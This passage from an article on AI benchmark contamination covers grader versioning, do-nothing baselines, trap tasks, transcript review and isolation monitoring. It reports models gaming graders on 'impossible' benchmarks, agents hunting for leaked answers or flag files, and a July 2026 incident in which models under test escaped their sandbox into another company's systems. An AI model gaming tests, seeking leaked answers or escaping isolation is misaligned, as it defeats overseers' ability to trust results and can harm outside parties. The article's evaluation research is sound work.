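Models can score lower with a search tool that lacks the supporting documents than with no search tool at all. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) compares the two conditions on questions that should require long web searches. Without tools, six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then gave the models a search tool over a fixed collection of documents, with everything that supported the answers removed. The average fell to 6.2%, and one model dropped from 44.5% to 8.0%.

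The irrelevant results apparently led the models away from answers they could have given from memory. This is a problem for closed-channel reruns. When an evaluator blocks a leaking page, the score can fall partly because the remaining pages mislead the agent. Comparing a run with the page blocked to a run without search would show whether this is happening.

*LiveBrowseComp* used 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts published within the previous 90 days, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Without tools, every model answered fewer than 2% of them. With search, scores were roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on the older benchmark, although people needed about as much effort for both. The questions will become less effective at ruling out memory as newer models train on later data.

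A rerun must also keep the grader the same. Liu, whose audit found the grader's actions in HAL's archive, used different versions of the grading software to score saved runs from τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench. On airline tasks, the newer criteria changed models' scores by −7 to +2.5 points, as large as many of the effects that evaluators attribute to leaks. On telecom tasks, a software error lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points, but the program still printed a normal-looking result. Liu recommends recording the grader's version with every score and publishing a task-by-task comparison whenever someone regrades old runs.

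Telling the system under test not to cheat is an easy substitute for a rerun because it leaves the tools in place, but it works only if the system obeys. The instruction can help estimate inflation, as in Kouremetis's experiment, but Angulo and colleagues do not accept it as a control.

### Do-nothing agents and planted traps

An agent that submits nothing should fail every task that requires work. If it passes, the evaluator has found a fault without making any model calls. The fault may be a leak, as when a kernel that does nothing in KernelBench returns the correct output already in memory, but more often it is a weak grading rule. TAU-bench Airline, for instance, marks some tasks as passed whenever the database is unchanged, because the gold solution only looks up information.

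Evaluators can also set traps for agents that do act. Hamin and Edelman describe "impossible" versions of common benchmarks that researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built. For example, if a test contradicts the written instructions, an agent can pass it only by ignoring them. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. These traps measure how often agents game the grader. To measure how often they use leaked answers, an evaluator would have to plant wrong answers, as Anthropic did in its experiment with hints.

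### What the records of a run can show

Transcript review is the main way to discover that an agent sought out an answer, but the volume of material makes it difficult. Kouremetis's 1,518 runs contained about 84,800 tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript, but manual checks during development showed that it missed more cheating in transcripts of over 100 messages, and the average transcript had 111. Kouremetis therefore added a second detector, a program that can catch, for example, a search for flag files 200 steps into a run. The program raised false alarms, since an agent may legitimately include the same command in an attack on the target server.

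Liu's graded fraction, the share of runs that reached the grader, reveals a different kind of error, in which ungraded runs are counted as failures. On the tasks in HAL's version of TAU-bench Airline whose solutions use the database, a general-purpose agent scored 13 points below an agent built for the benchmark. Only 51% of the general agent's runs had reached the grader, compared with 98% of the specialised agent's, and HAL had recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing runs, the general agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared.

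Most of that improvement came from tasks that an agent can pass without changing the database. On tasks that required a change, the general agent's score rose only from 28% to 33%. The corrected comparison is fairer because both agents face the same rule, but a do-nothing baseline would still help readers interpret it.

The graded fraction does not detect leaks directly, but it could have warned users of HAL's archive because the grader added the gold actions to the records it scored. A provenance tag on each action, showing whether the agent, the simulated user or the grader produced it, would have prevented that problem. Adding such a tag during the run is much easier than working out the origin of each action afterwards.

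### Monitoring isolation and disclosing it

Evaluators also need evidence that the test environment stayed isolated. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models under test broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems. A transcript is weak evidence of isolation because a system that escapes may be able to alter it. Angulo and colleagues recommend monitoring network traffic from outside the environment and checking the boundary again after the run.

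They also propose a short disclosure form to accompany each published score. For each of the five types of contamination, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". The "unknown" option matters because outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models. Evaluators have less reason to enter "unknown" for acquired answers, since they have their own transcripts and can usually check.

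Nobody can verify a completed form from outside, and an evaluator could enter "controlled" without evidence. Even one of the paper's own examples wrongly marks acquired answers as "controlled" because the network was off and someone had reviewed the transcripts. Nobody had monitored the boundary, so the entry should be "unknown" under the paper's rule.
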